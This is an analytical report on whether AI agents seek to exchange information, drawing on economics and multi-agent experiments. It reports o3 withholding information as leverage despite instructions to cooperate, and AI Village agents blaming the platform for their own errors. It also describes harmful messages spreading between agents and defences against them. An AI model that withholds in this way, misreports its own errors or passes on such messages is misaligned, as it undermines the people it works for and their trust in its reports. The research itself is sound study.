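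In a second setting, agents met briefly in pairs and then forgot the conversation, except for what they had saved in files. Agents that carried one of the more successful messages passed it on in about half their meetings. At that rate, the message would keep spreading through a large population if each carrier met more than two new agents on average. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant. Sonnet 4.6 refused to cooperate and warned its partner, but GPT-5.4, which had resisted the belief in AI dominance, was about as susceptible here as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

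Agents also spread the messages less when they had a task to do, mostly because they got distracted and forgot, and they were more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network. The researchers' usual methods failed to produce a message that kept spreading on a simulated social network. The researchers found several attempts on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, but none that was very successful. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

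The best defence was a short warning about self-spreading ideas. It made agents almost completely immune and held up against attempts to develop messages that could overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded its partner to remove the harmful message from its files, help that an isolated agent would not have received.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread over a network of who can read whose messages, and the model reproduces the broad course of adoption in logs of attacks on teams of agents. This suggests that an agent's risk depends partly on whom its partners listen to. In the programming project, harmful and harmless beliefs alike mostly failed to spread when they had to pass through one intermediary. When the partners belong to other companies, the agent may be unable to find out whom they listen to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that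 a compromise can start with another organisation's agent and reach a company's own network by a route the company can neither see nor control. The two battery agents would face this problem.

Identity checks help if they are strict enough. Suppose 10% of strangers are hostile, and a check passes every friendly agent but only one hostile agent in a hundred. About 0.11% of those that pass are hostile, which is slightly too many for an agent whose threshold is 0.1%. If the check passes only one hostile agent in a thousand, the share falls to about 0.011%, and the agent can safely talk to those that pass. Agents can also sign their messages cryptographically, as some of OpenAI's agents did in 2026. But a signature proves only who sent a message, so a trusted partner that has picked up a harmful instruction will send it with a valid signature.

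Another option is to communicate only within a small group. The genetically identical robots in the 2007 experiment could signal honestly without putting themselves at a disadvantage, because helping another robot also helped copies of their own genes. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a review, similarly links a swarm's performance to how closely each robot's interests match the group's.

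Keeping the group small matters even when every member seems trustworthy. Suppose several agents know the same useful fact, so that one friendly reply is enough, and each has a 0.05% chance of being hostile. With *g* = 1 and *L* = 1,000, an agent expects to gain about 0.5 by writing to one of them, roughly break even by writing to two, and lose about 0.5 by writing to three. Each extra receiver adds risk but almost no new information.

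A message that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead the other copies. Papadopoulos and colleagues found large differences in susceptibility between models, so a group of different models may stop a message that would spread through a group of copies.

### When others know that an agent is informed

Information can harm an agent even if it is true and contains no hidden instructions. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer used an imaginary corn market to show that people who want to share a risk may be worse off if they learn the outcome too early. The same reasoning applies to insurance.

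Suppose two agents each own a data centre worth 100, and a flood will destroy exactly one of them, with equal probability. Each agent's utility is the square root of what it owns, which makes it averse to risk. If they agree in advance to split whatever survives, each is certain to have 50, for a utility of about 7.07. If a forecaster first announces which data centre will flood, the owner of the other one has no reason to agree to the split. Before the announcement, each agent therefore has an even chance of ending up with 100 or nothing, for an average utility of 5. That is as good as having 25 for certain, so each would pay up to 25 of its guaranteed 50 to prevent the announcement.

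Now suppose that only one agent hears the forecast. The outcome for that agent depends on whether the other knows this:

| What the agent knows | Its average utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and neither does the other agent | 7.07 |
| The forecast, in secret | 8.54 |
| The forecast, and the other agent knows that it has heard it | 5 |

If the agent hears the forecast in secret, it signs the insurance agreement only if its own data centre is going to flood. If the other agent knows that the first has heard the forecast, it takes the first agent's willingness to sign as a warning and refuses, even without knowing what the forecast was. Neither agent then has insurance.

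*The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* (Schlee, 2001) identifies conditions under which better information makes everyone in a market worse off. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find a similar effect for people who might cause accidents. Learning about their own risk helps them prevent accidents, but an insurer may then put them in a more expensive category, so the information can leave them worse off overall.

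The problem depends on timing and on what agents can do with the forecast. The forecast does no harm if the two agents sign first and hear it afterwards. If it gives the owner time to move the equipment, it could save 100 and be worth more than the insurance. Hirshleifer likewise found that public information becomes useful once people can change what they produce. An agent that expects to share risks with others therefore has a reason to delay some messages, or to prove that it hasn't read them, but not to avoid information in general.

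Traders in the corn market can also have a motive to share information. A trader who secretly learns which of two future states will occur can raise its expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it at once, nobody gains, because prices adjust immediately. But a trader who keeps the news secret while buying and then publishes it can reach 10.88, because its purchases rise in value when everyone else finds out.

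### Choosing partners and content

To use the break-even rule, an agent needs information about others so it can estimate *p*. Suppose again that 10% of strangers are hostile, with *g* = 1 and *L* = 1,000. An agent that can't tell which strangers are hostile should stay silent, and gains nothing. If it could identify them with certainty, it would talk to the rest and expect to gain 0.9 per stranger. The danger of talking therefore gives it a reason to learn about other agents. It could learn some of this by watching them, but a stranger's past partners may know things it can't observe, and they can warn it about threats it hasn't met.

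The loss *L* also depends on the message. The conductivity agent might lose a lot by revealing its best material but very little by revealing one it has already rejected. If a hostile receiver could use the message about the rejected material to cause a loss of only 5, the agent can send it as long as the chance of hostility is below about 17%. The agent may therefore be able to share failed tests safely with receivers it should not trust with successful ones.

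Security would replace the motive to communicate only if an agent couldn't tell friends from enemies, faced a loss it couldn't limit or recover from, and needed nothing that others know. More often, security determines whom an agent talks to, what it says and when. That can still remove much of the value of exchange, because a cautious agent least trusts strangers who have seen different data, and the partners that seem safest are often copies or close allies that have seen the same data.

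## What remains to be wanted when needs are met

The claim that well-resourced agents turn to ideas resembles the psychologist Abraham Maslow's 1943 proposal that people meet their needs in a rough order, starting with food and safety and ending with the full use of their abilities. By analogy, an agent with all the energy and computing power it can use might move on to conversation.

The analogy to Maslow's hierarchy is weak, because human needs get much of their order from hunger and fear, which crowd out other concerns. An agent that follows Omohundro's resource balance principle only compares how much a little more of each resource would help. It might look for information before it has a secure power supply, since information could help it find one. Maslow noted that people, too, seek knowledge partly to feel safe. What an agent still wants once it has plenty depends on its final goal,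 particularly on how much each further improvement is worth.

### How much is left to gain

An agent with certain goals can always use more resources. Suppose an agent wants to prove as many theorems as possible and values each one as much as the last. Its output is *A* × *R*, where *R* is its computing power and *A* is the number of theorems it proves per unit of computing power. Doubling *R* always doubles the output, so this agent can never be sufficiently resourced.

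The agent still has a use for information, because raising *A* by 1% adds as much as raising *R* by 1%. Suppose that each day it can either acquire 1,000 processors or learn methods from other agents that make all its processors 1% more productive. With 10,000 processors, it should acquire more, for a gain of 10%. With 10 million, it should learn, because another 1,000 would add only 0.01%. The agent turns to exchange as it gets richer, even though it will never have enough. But if it could use its processors to acquire more, adding say 2% each day however many it had, it would never switch to learning.

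For many other goals, each extra unit of a resource helps less than the one before. Suppose the conductivity agent wants to predict how long materials last, and its expected error is 1/*C* + 1/*D*, where *C* is its computing power and *D* its stock of ageing data, in suitable units. With *C* = 100 and *D* = 10, the error is 0.11. Doubling the computing power lowers it only to 0.105, while doubling the data lowers it to 0.06. Such an agent shifts its effort to whichever resource is scarce, which here is data that another agent holds.

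This case fits the claim best, but the effect wears off. Once the agent has received another 90 units of data, one more unit of data is worth no more to it than one more unit of computing power. The agent could also be short of something no message can supply, such as time or permission to build a factory.

A satiable goal is one that an agent can fully achieve, after which more effort only makes it more likely to stay achieved. Suppose an agent's only goal is for an archive to survive the century, and the agent estimates a 99.9% chance that it will. If survival is worth 1 and loss is worth 0, the agent's expected value is already 0.999. Perfect information could not raise that above 1, so all the information other agents could send it is worth at most 0.1% of the goal's value. If the estimated chance of survival were 90%, the limit would be 10%.

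Exchange can still be a high priority when the agent has little to gain from it. If the agent cares only about the archive, it has no better use for its spare resources than pursuing the last 0.1%. Bostrom made a similar point about an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It could keep checking its count forever, because it could never be completely certain the count was right.

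But even a very small drawback would then stop the agent from communicating. By the break-even rule, even a message that would remove all remaining risk is worth sending only if the chance that the receiver would destroy the archive is below 0.1%. That limit always equals the agent's current chance of failure, so an agent becomes more selective about its partners as its chance of success rises. Developers could also build an agent that stops working on a goal once its chance of success passes some threshold. It would have no reason to ask anyone anything until some event lowered its estimate.

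When an agent has nearly completed its main goal, minor goals can take over. If the archive agent had a faint liking for new ideas, worth 1% as much as the archive, satisfying it could be worth ten times as much as anything left to do for the archive. Designers might even make curiosity the main goal. *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) proposes societies of agents that receive no outside rewards and act only from curiosity. Such agents might well seek to exchange information, but only because their designers made them curious.

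### The case for quiet

Even a slight preference for quiet would lead an agent whose needs are met to communicate less. New ideas can create new tasks, cast doubt on old conclusions and perhaps change what the agent cares about, so an agent content with its situation could reasonably decline them. This objection is hard to dismiss because the argument for exchange depends on its usefulness for other goals, and a satisfied agent has few of those left.

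The Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, held a similar view about people. He made freedom from disturbance (*ataraxia*) a central part of the good life. He thought that pleasure can vary but cannot increase once pain and want are gone, which makes it what this report calls a satiable goal.

Good's theorem does not answer the objection, because his formula does not include the disturbance a message causes the agent. If that disturbance reduces utility by *d*, a message is worth *V* − *d*. For the archive agent, *V* is at most 0.1% of the goal's value, so the agent has sufficient reason to stop listening if *d* is larger than that.

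Nobody knows whether present AI systems have experiences, so it is also unknown whether they could enjoy peace of mind. But a preference for quiet can also show up in behaviour. An agent that gives up something it values to close a channel carrying useful, harmless messages prefers quiet in the sense that matters here, whether or not it feels anything. It might also close the channel simply because messages take up processing time, which is an ordinary drawback of communication.

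Anthropic tested the preferences of its Claude Opus 4 model for the May 2025 system card, a document that reports a developer's tests of a new model. The researchers repeatedly offered the model two tasks and asked it to complete the one it preferred. Some of the options were to do nothing or to end the interaction. The model ranked 90% of tasks with a positive or ambiguous impact above these options, and 87.2% of harmful tasks below them. It also favoured open-ended tasks such as "Do anything you like" over specific ones. It chose inactivity mainly to avoid doing harm. However, developers train models to complete tasks, so this result may be weak evidence about agents with other training.

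Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a later test in which models had to choose between a beneficial change in their own circumstances and an improvement in how helpful or harmless they were. Opus 5 chose the change in its circumstances in 41% of the trades against helpfulness. Across the models tested, the most popular changes gave them information about themselves or a say in decisions that affected them, ahead of changes related to continuity or relationships. In interviews, Opus 5 also asked for feedback on how its actions affected users, and rarely appealed to self-preservation or to avoiding bad experiences.

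These answers sound more like requests for a communication channel than for quiet, though the channel would be with Anthropic, not other agents. They are also hard to interpret. Opus 5 warned in 96.9% of responses that its reports about itself were unreliable, and said in 74.1% that training might explain its positive answers. Anthropic thinks the training data may explain even these warnings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 likewise describes Mythos 5 as settled and content, but adds that the model repeatedly asked researchers to check its answers against evidence of its internal states.

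One reply to the objection is that an agent whose needs are met must still know its surroundings to keep them met. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a threat that will destroy the archive unless the agent hears about it in time. An agent that listens to nobody has a 9.6% chance of losing the archive within ten years. If warnings from others let it stop nine out of ten threats, the chance falls to 1%. An agent that never listened would therefore not be justified in its 99.9% confidence.

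Epicurus gave a version of this reply. He valued the study of nature because it removed people's fear of the gods and of death, but he added that people without such fears would not need it. The ancient Sceptics claimed that calm came from no longer trying to settle such questions. The reply also fails for an agent that cares only about its current internal state, since ignorance would serve it just as well until a threat arrived.

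Even when the reply works, it justifies only a limited kind of exchange. Someone who wants to sleep safely installs a smoke alarm, which stays silent unless there is a fire. Similarly, a calm agent could want a few reliable sources of warnings but no general conversation. It might have to warn others in return, but it would have little reason to share its ideas about batteries.

### Two instances with nothing to do

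Several researchers have left language models without a task and recorded what the models did. For the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic connected two instances of the model and gave them only an open-ended instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the instances soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation.

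Most of the conversations then turned to lavish thanks and talk of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, rows of emoji and blank messages. One contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that it emerged without intentional training. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points.

The two instances were copies with the same instructions, so they had no observations to pass on and little else to exchange. By the end, they were exchanging almost nothing. When they could stop at any time, they typically did so after about seven turns, before reaching the blissful stage. This is evidence against a strong wish to keep talking. The blissful state also occurred in tests where the model had a task or a role to play, with about 13% of interactions reaching it within 50 turns.

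In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reports a similar experiment with 200 conversations between instances of each model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's or Mythos Preview's. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. 57% of Opus 4.6's conversations dwindled to single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended with the instances discussing, coherently but in circles, why they couldn't end the conversation.

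Some pairs started by inventing a small task or question to pursue together, but this structure faded within a few turns. Anthropic describes a "lack of directedness" when models have no external objective. The tests did not find that stronger models conversed with more purpose, or that models kept similar interests from one generation to the next. If a need for conversation came with intelligence, one would expect at least the second.

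Other researchers have looked for similar habits in conversations between models. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, report that stable sets of behaviours that don't depend on the topic emerge in open-ended discussions. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), pairs of models continued from 50 different opening sentences, and in 35 cases they were repeating each other within 25 turns.

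The blog post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports that two instances of GPT-5.2 talking to each other tend to start building things. In one conversation they drafted a career plan for somebody. Each asked the other for the person's details, but neither had them and there was no one else to ask. The theory of convergent goals would predict such requests from agents with a task.

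Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the blissful conversations to a slight bias that grows as a model keeps building on its own output. If each turn made a conversation 10% more spiritual, it would be about 17 times as spiritual after 30 turns. On this account, the ending reflects a small tendency magnified by repetition, so it isn't evidence of a strong preference. The tendency can also run against calm, and another post, *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?*, asks why that model resists settling into the usual loop.

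### One agent and an operator

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, let single agents work alone or message a human operator, who gave minimal replies and did not start conversations. He told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and agents could store notes for later cycles.

The agents set themselves projects in seven of the 18 runs, built philosophical theories about their own nature in another seven, and ran experiments on themselves in the remaining four. All the agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 worked on projects, and all those running on Claude Opus 4.1 worked on philosophy. In one project, an o3 agent designed a search algorithm based on the behaviour of ants, wrote code for it and looked for bugs by reasoning through what the program would do.

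The number of messages agents sent to the operator varied just as much between models. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 8.3 per run, Opus 4.1 averaged 7.7, and o3 averaged 0.7. Averaged over the six models, agents used their notes more than six times as often as they wrote to the operator. Some messages sought information. For example, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent asked what its purpose was and requested examples of emergence, the topic it had chosen to study. But the models differed too much for the experiment to support the claim that agents have a general drive to communicate.

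The instructions probably mattered too. They described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose actively what to explore, which discourages doing nothing. They also mentioned the operator, which could have been enough to prompt an agent to send messages. Szeider considers training on human-written text the most plausible explanation for what the agents did.

No agent in the study asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session, even though acquiring resources and staying in operation are among the best-supported convergent goals. This is probably because the agents had no lasting goal that more resources or continued operation would serve. For the same reason, idle agents' weak interest in exchange is only weak evidence against the claim.

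### Moltbook and the AI Village

Agents that work for different people should have more to tell one another than two copies of the same agent do. Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit on which AI agents post, comment and vote. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the site's homepage listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Even if every post came from a different agent, nearly half of the agents would never have started a discussion.

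Little of this activity looks like sustained exchange. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examined whether agents reciprocated replies and whether their conversations lasted. It concludes that Moltbook may largely be "a thin simulacrum of human online behavior" that looks like social media but lacks sustained exchange. It also allows that agents may have a social life that looks very different from human conversation.

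Attention was also extremely uneven. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal division than in human social and economic systems. The great majority of posts therefore drew almost no visible response, but upvotes don't measure how much information spread, because an agent can learn from a post without voting for it.

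It is also uncertain how much of the activity the agents initiated. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a society with no human users in the loop, but *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says more cautiously that agents "may operate autonomously" and warns of doubts about the data's validity. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz whose title calls Moltbook a network "Any Human Can Control". An outside observer often can't tell whether an agent posted by choice or on its owner's instructions. Even an agent acting alone was on a site built for posting, and models are trained on a great many human discussions from such sites.

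The AI Village is a smaller experiment that has run for much longer. The non-profit AI Digest started it in 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours a day. By the time Asterisk published *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the Village had 27 agents running for eight hours a day. Organisers usually set the goals, but every few weeks they let the agents choose their own. These have ranged from philosophical conversations with humans to a program that fetches NASA's picture of the day. Asterisk notes that the Village is not a controlled experiment.

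AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* summarises one of these weeks, in which Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a newsletter of eight articles about AI. The agents spent much of the week documenting supposed faults in the platform that were probably their own mistakes. They then took an hour to share two screenshots, which only one agent managed to open. A language model wrote the summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors.

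AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reports that about six weeks later the agents made art, news digests and NASA programs, and still blamed the platform for mistakes that were mostly their own. They put effort into reporting what they had found, so they were inclined to share information. But sharing had not corrected the error, much as copying in Rogers' model can preserve behaviour that no longer works.

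The organisers' messages also influenced how the agents used their freedom. In October 2025 the organisers mentioned that agents could work alone. In December, AI Digest (2025) asked them to choose something entirely new and to record that request in their memories. Agents that follow such suggestions are partly carrying out a task, even in a week without an assigned goal.

An interest in ideas among idle agents could also come from training on human text, which includes accounts of people who discuss philosophy in their spare time, join forums and start newsletters. The training text also includes novels, which could explain why simulated agents act out dramas. Shaastra's *how ai agents societies evolve* describes societies in which agents set fire to a virtual police station or fell in love, and order broke down in every world but one. If the interest in ideas has the same origin as these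 dramas, different training could remove it.

The free-time experiments also don't give the model a goal, which the claim requires. Having no task is different from having satisfied a goal, and a model without a goal has no instrumental reason to want anything. A closer test would give agents a goal and more resources than they could use, but give some of the information they need only to other agents, and then check whether they ask for it.

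## What controlled experiments with language-model agents show

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to such a test, and they record who writes, reads, asks and answers.

### Signalling and listening

Researchers can measure the two sides of an exchange separately. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) defines positive signalling as sending a message that carries information about the sender, and positive listening as acting differently because of a message received. An agent that posts its readings on a board nobody looks at shows positive signalling without any positive listening.

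Even if both occur, it's possible that neither agent wants to communicate. A hiker walking home may leave footprints that a lost stranger follows to the road, without intending to guide anyone. Better evidence of a wish to communicate would be a sender that behaves differently when it expects somebody to receive its message, or a receiver that gives something up to hear from others.

### Two halves of one calculation

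*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that did not know they had anyone to communicate with. A July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents used a shared software cache as a message board prompted the study.

Each run used four copies of one model. Two of them each held half of a calculation. For example, one had to sum the digits of 861298 and the other the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither could see the other's number. The remaining two agents had short problems they could solve alone.

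The instructions offered each agent a store attached to its workspace, where it could save intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. They didn't mention other agents, but all four agents shared one store. Each agent had up to 20 steps, and at each step it could list the entry names, read an entry, write one, or submit its answer. Nothing showed which agent had written an entry. The instructions also told each agent to "check your workspace again before submitting".

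In one run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, all four agents began by listing the store and found it empty. One of the two agents with half of the calculation noted that its task did not supply the other half, then saved its digit sum, 34. Its partner saved 39. Both used the labels their tasks gave the two halves. When they listed the store again, each saw the other's label, read the value, checked the list once more and submitted 34 × 39 = 1,326. The run took less than three minutes.

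The agents with separate problems also exchanged a value, but by accident. Both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", so the second answer, 77, replaced the first, 52. The agent that had saved 52 read back 77, concluded that it was wrong and submitted 52. The study's main measure counts any run in which an agent reads something another agent wrote, so it can include accidental exchanges like this one.

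Abrahamsson and colleagues ran each of nine models 50 or 100 times and excluded runs that broke down, for example because an agent's replies had the wrong format. The table gives the number of valid runs in which each event happened.

| Model | Valid runs | An agent with half the calculation saved something | An agent read another's entry | Both halves' agents gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
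| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 | 49 | 45 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49 | 34 | 26 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models differed mainly in whether they saved anything. When agents listed the entries in the store and saw someone else's, they went on to read it in 493 of 501 runs. When the researchers put both halves in the store before the runs began, even Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had saved nothing in 100 runs, got the joint answer right in all 50 runs. A company's larger models were not reliably more likely to save their results than its smaller ones.

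To check that the answers travelled through the store, the researchers gave three of the models a store that looked identical but was private. With GPT-6 Astra, the number of runs in which both agents were right fell from 49 of 50 to 0. In an independent version of the experiment that a second researcher built from a written description, it fell from 47 of 50 to 0. Astra's agents still saved results in every run, and they used the store more than before, repeatedly checking for a value that never appeared.

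The researchers also removed the instruction to check the workspace again. In both versions, a GPT-6 Astra agent then read another's entry in only 1 of 50 runs, down from all 50. Every agent still listed the store once at the start, but none listed it again after its partner had written something. At least one of the two partners saved a result in 28 runs in one version and 23 in the other, also down from all 50.

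Abrahamsson and colleagues think the agents were keeping notes for themselves, since they saved results about equally often whether or not anyone else could see them. The comparison can't rule out that the agents were writing for others, because the instructions were the same in both conditions and an agent writing for others would have saved results in both. The researchers acknowledge that testing this would require varying the information agents have about their readers.

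The agents' recorded reasoning is more informative. Of 381 agents that held half of a calculation and read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process, and 20 did so before seeing anyone else's entry. None of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents mentioned one. Most agents seem simply to have looked up a name that appeared in their task.

Removing one sentence led agents that lacked half of the answer to stop looking, even though they had plenty of steps left. This need not count against a drive to seek information, because they had no reason to expect that a private store they had found empty would fill up by itself. Given their own probabilities, looking again had no expected value under Good's formula.

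The results also depend on wording. When the second researcher wrote new tasks and instructions with the same structure, both GPT-6 Astra agents got the answer in only 13 of 50 runs, though a lower reasoning setting may explain part of the drop. GPT-5 nano's agents never both got the answer. They read one another's entries in 17 of the 50 reworded runs, but mostly because several agents had chosen the same names, such as "calc" and "temp".

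### Numbers with no agreed meaning

An agent that can use another's private notes might also respond to messages that were never meant to tell it anything. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Numbers Start Talking* with pairs of agents playing simple games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Before choosing, each agent saw ten numbers. In one condition, the other agent produced them after being told to communicate through them. In another, it produced them without any instruction to communicate. In a third, a computer program generated them at random.

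The agents that had to communicate produced a kind of signal. In single-round games, the five most common numbers made up between 65% and 100% of everything they sent in decimal form, and many of these came from the game's payoffs. For example, in a game where both players earned 5 by cooperating, 65% of the numbers GPT-4o sent were 5s.

The researchers then tested whether a receiver's choice depended on the most common number in the message. They ran this test separately for different models, games and personalities. They found no dependence in 53 tests with the program's random numbers. They found it in 21 of 60 tests with agents that had been told to communicate, and in 23 of 57 with agents that had not been told to. Chance alone would produce about three positive results in each group. Receivers therefore responded to unintended signals at least as often as to intended ones.

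The effects on cooperation were inconsistent. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents with a selfish personality cooperated 2% of the time after exchanging messages in English, but 53% of the time after exchanging decimal numbers. Standard theory predicts that non-binding messages make no difference in this game.

Mistral Large agents with a cooperative personality cooperated at least 85% of the time in most conditions, but only about 60% of the time when the program injected random numbers. Because even a channel that carries no information can change what agents do, a difference in behaviour after agents gain a channel is weak evidence that they are using it to inform each other.

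### Withholding when sharing is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents answer when others ask them for help. Ten copies of a model worked together for 20 rounds. Each began with different pieces of information from a set of 100, and always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Agents could ask, answer and submit finished tasks as often as they liked, and an agent that sent a piece kept its own copy.

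Each agent earned money only from its own tasks, so sending information brought it no direct gain or loss. But the instructions told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue. In the terms used earlier, the sender's loss *c* was zero, so an agent that gave any weight to the others' gains should have sent whatever they asked for.

The best policy was to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as possible. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can complete about 200 in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204.

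The researchers also ran versions in which the system sent every request for the agents, or answered every request for them. They then tried three remedies without this automation:

- instructions that spelled out the best policy;
- a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of what a task earned;
- hiding the other agents' revenue, public notices, and the agent's own private notes from earlier rounds.

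The table shows the number of completed tasks as a percentage of the program's 204.

| Model | Original set-up | Requests automated | Answers automated | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sending | Others' results hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
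| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini mainly failed to cooperate. When answers were automated, all three models completed more than 90% of the possible tasks, so they could make requests and submit tasks. When requests were automated instead, they completed less than 20%, which the researchers attribute to the models withholding information.

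Withholding can't be the whole explanation, however. o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17% when requests were made automatically, although this should only have helped it. It still answered about 77% of requests, but failed to submit about 39% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces. The extra messages may have distracted it from its own work.

The evidence of deliberate withholding is strongest for o3. A keyword search found talk of withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of its private notes, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything so that it could "retain what I need", although it would have kept a copy of anything it sent. The bonus raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. GPT-5 mini proposed direct swaps. Both models sought information from others but treated their own as something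 to trade, as a self-interested agent might.

Spelling out the policy helped most of the other models more. It doubled GPT-5 mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 78%. Hiding the other agents' results helped several models but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%, perhaps because it had used those results to coordinate.

The study found no clear relation between a model's results and its general capability, as measured by its rating on the public ranking Chatbot Arena. The correlation was 0.16, and o3 completed only a third as many tasks as the less capable o3-mini. With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

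### Asking and volunteering

In that experiment, a public directory showed agents whom to ask. Without one, an agent has to decide whether to ask for information or volunteer its own. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared asking with volunteering in a tabletop puzzle. Two agents on opposite sides of a table had to put objects in the right bins. Each knew only some of the rules, for example that two objects belonged in the same bin, and could reach only part of the table. Moving an object, asking a question and sharing a rule each used up a turn.

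The researchers trained small models on sample games, using different sets of permitted actions. They also tested a checker program that screened out actions that broke the rules or repeated known information. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model when it wrote out its reasoning first.

| What both agents could do | Games solved | Games solved with the checker |
|---|---|---|
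| Ask and volunteer | 59% | 89% |
| Ask, and answer questions | 57% | 83% |
| Volunteer only | 37% | 65% |
| Neither | 38% | 54% |

Without the checker, agents that could only volunteer information did no better than silent ones. About 79% of what they shared was redundant. To volunteer something useful, an agent has to work out what its partner doesn't know, whereas a partner who asks a question tells it directly. Asking first had the same advantage in Chu and Shen's test with the service manual.

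A version of Llama 3.1 that neither communicated nor wrote out its reasoning still solved 85% of games without the checker, largely by trial and error. This is a problem for the claim that well-resourced agents pursue information exchange, because an agent with resources to spare can fail many times and may not need to ask. But trial and error works only when the agent can test its guesses, and the conductivity agent would have to wait years to find out whether a guess about ageing was right.

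Thirty people also played the puzzle with the trained agents. They solved 92% of games with partners that could ask for and volunteer information and 91% with silent partners, in about the same number of steps. But the silent partners made nearly twice as many rejected placements, and people found them the most confusing. People sent silent partners about three messages per game, as many as they sent to partners that could reply. Apparently they kept communicating even when they gained nothing from it. None of these experiments tested whether the models would do the same.

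### When seeing more makes a group worse off

Sharing can also harm a group whose members have conflicting interests. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small Qwen model play six games for 20 rounds each. Agents could not send messages, and by default they saw only a summary of how the group had done in the last round. The researchers then added between 0 and 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past choices. With 90 links, every agent could see the other nine.

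In three of the games, the choices that attracted individual agents also tended to help the group. In one, an agent that discovered a better option made it available to everyone. More links improved the group's results in two of these games and made no clear difference in the third, where agents cooperated almost regardless of what they saw.

In the other three games, individual and group interests conflicted, and more links tended to lower the group's results. One was a public-goods game in which each agent decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into a common pool. Each token in the pool earned the group five tokens but returned only half a token to the contributor. The group did best when agents could not see one another's individual choices. When they could, they mostly copied low contributions.

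A variant of this game paid out only if total contributions reached a threshold. The group's total payoff fell from 3,628 with no links to 3,057 with 40, recovered to about 3,572 with 70, and dropped to 2,793 with all 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that seeing others' choices spreads free-riding but can also help agents reach the threshold together. They are cautious about the recovery because results varied widely between runs at those settings.

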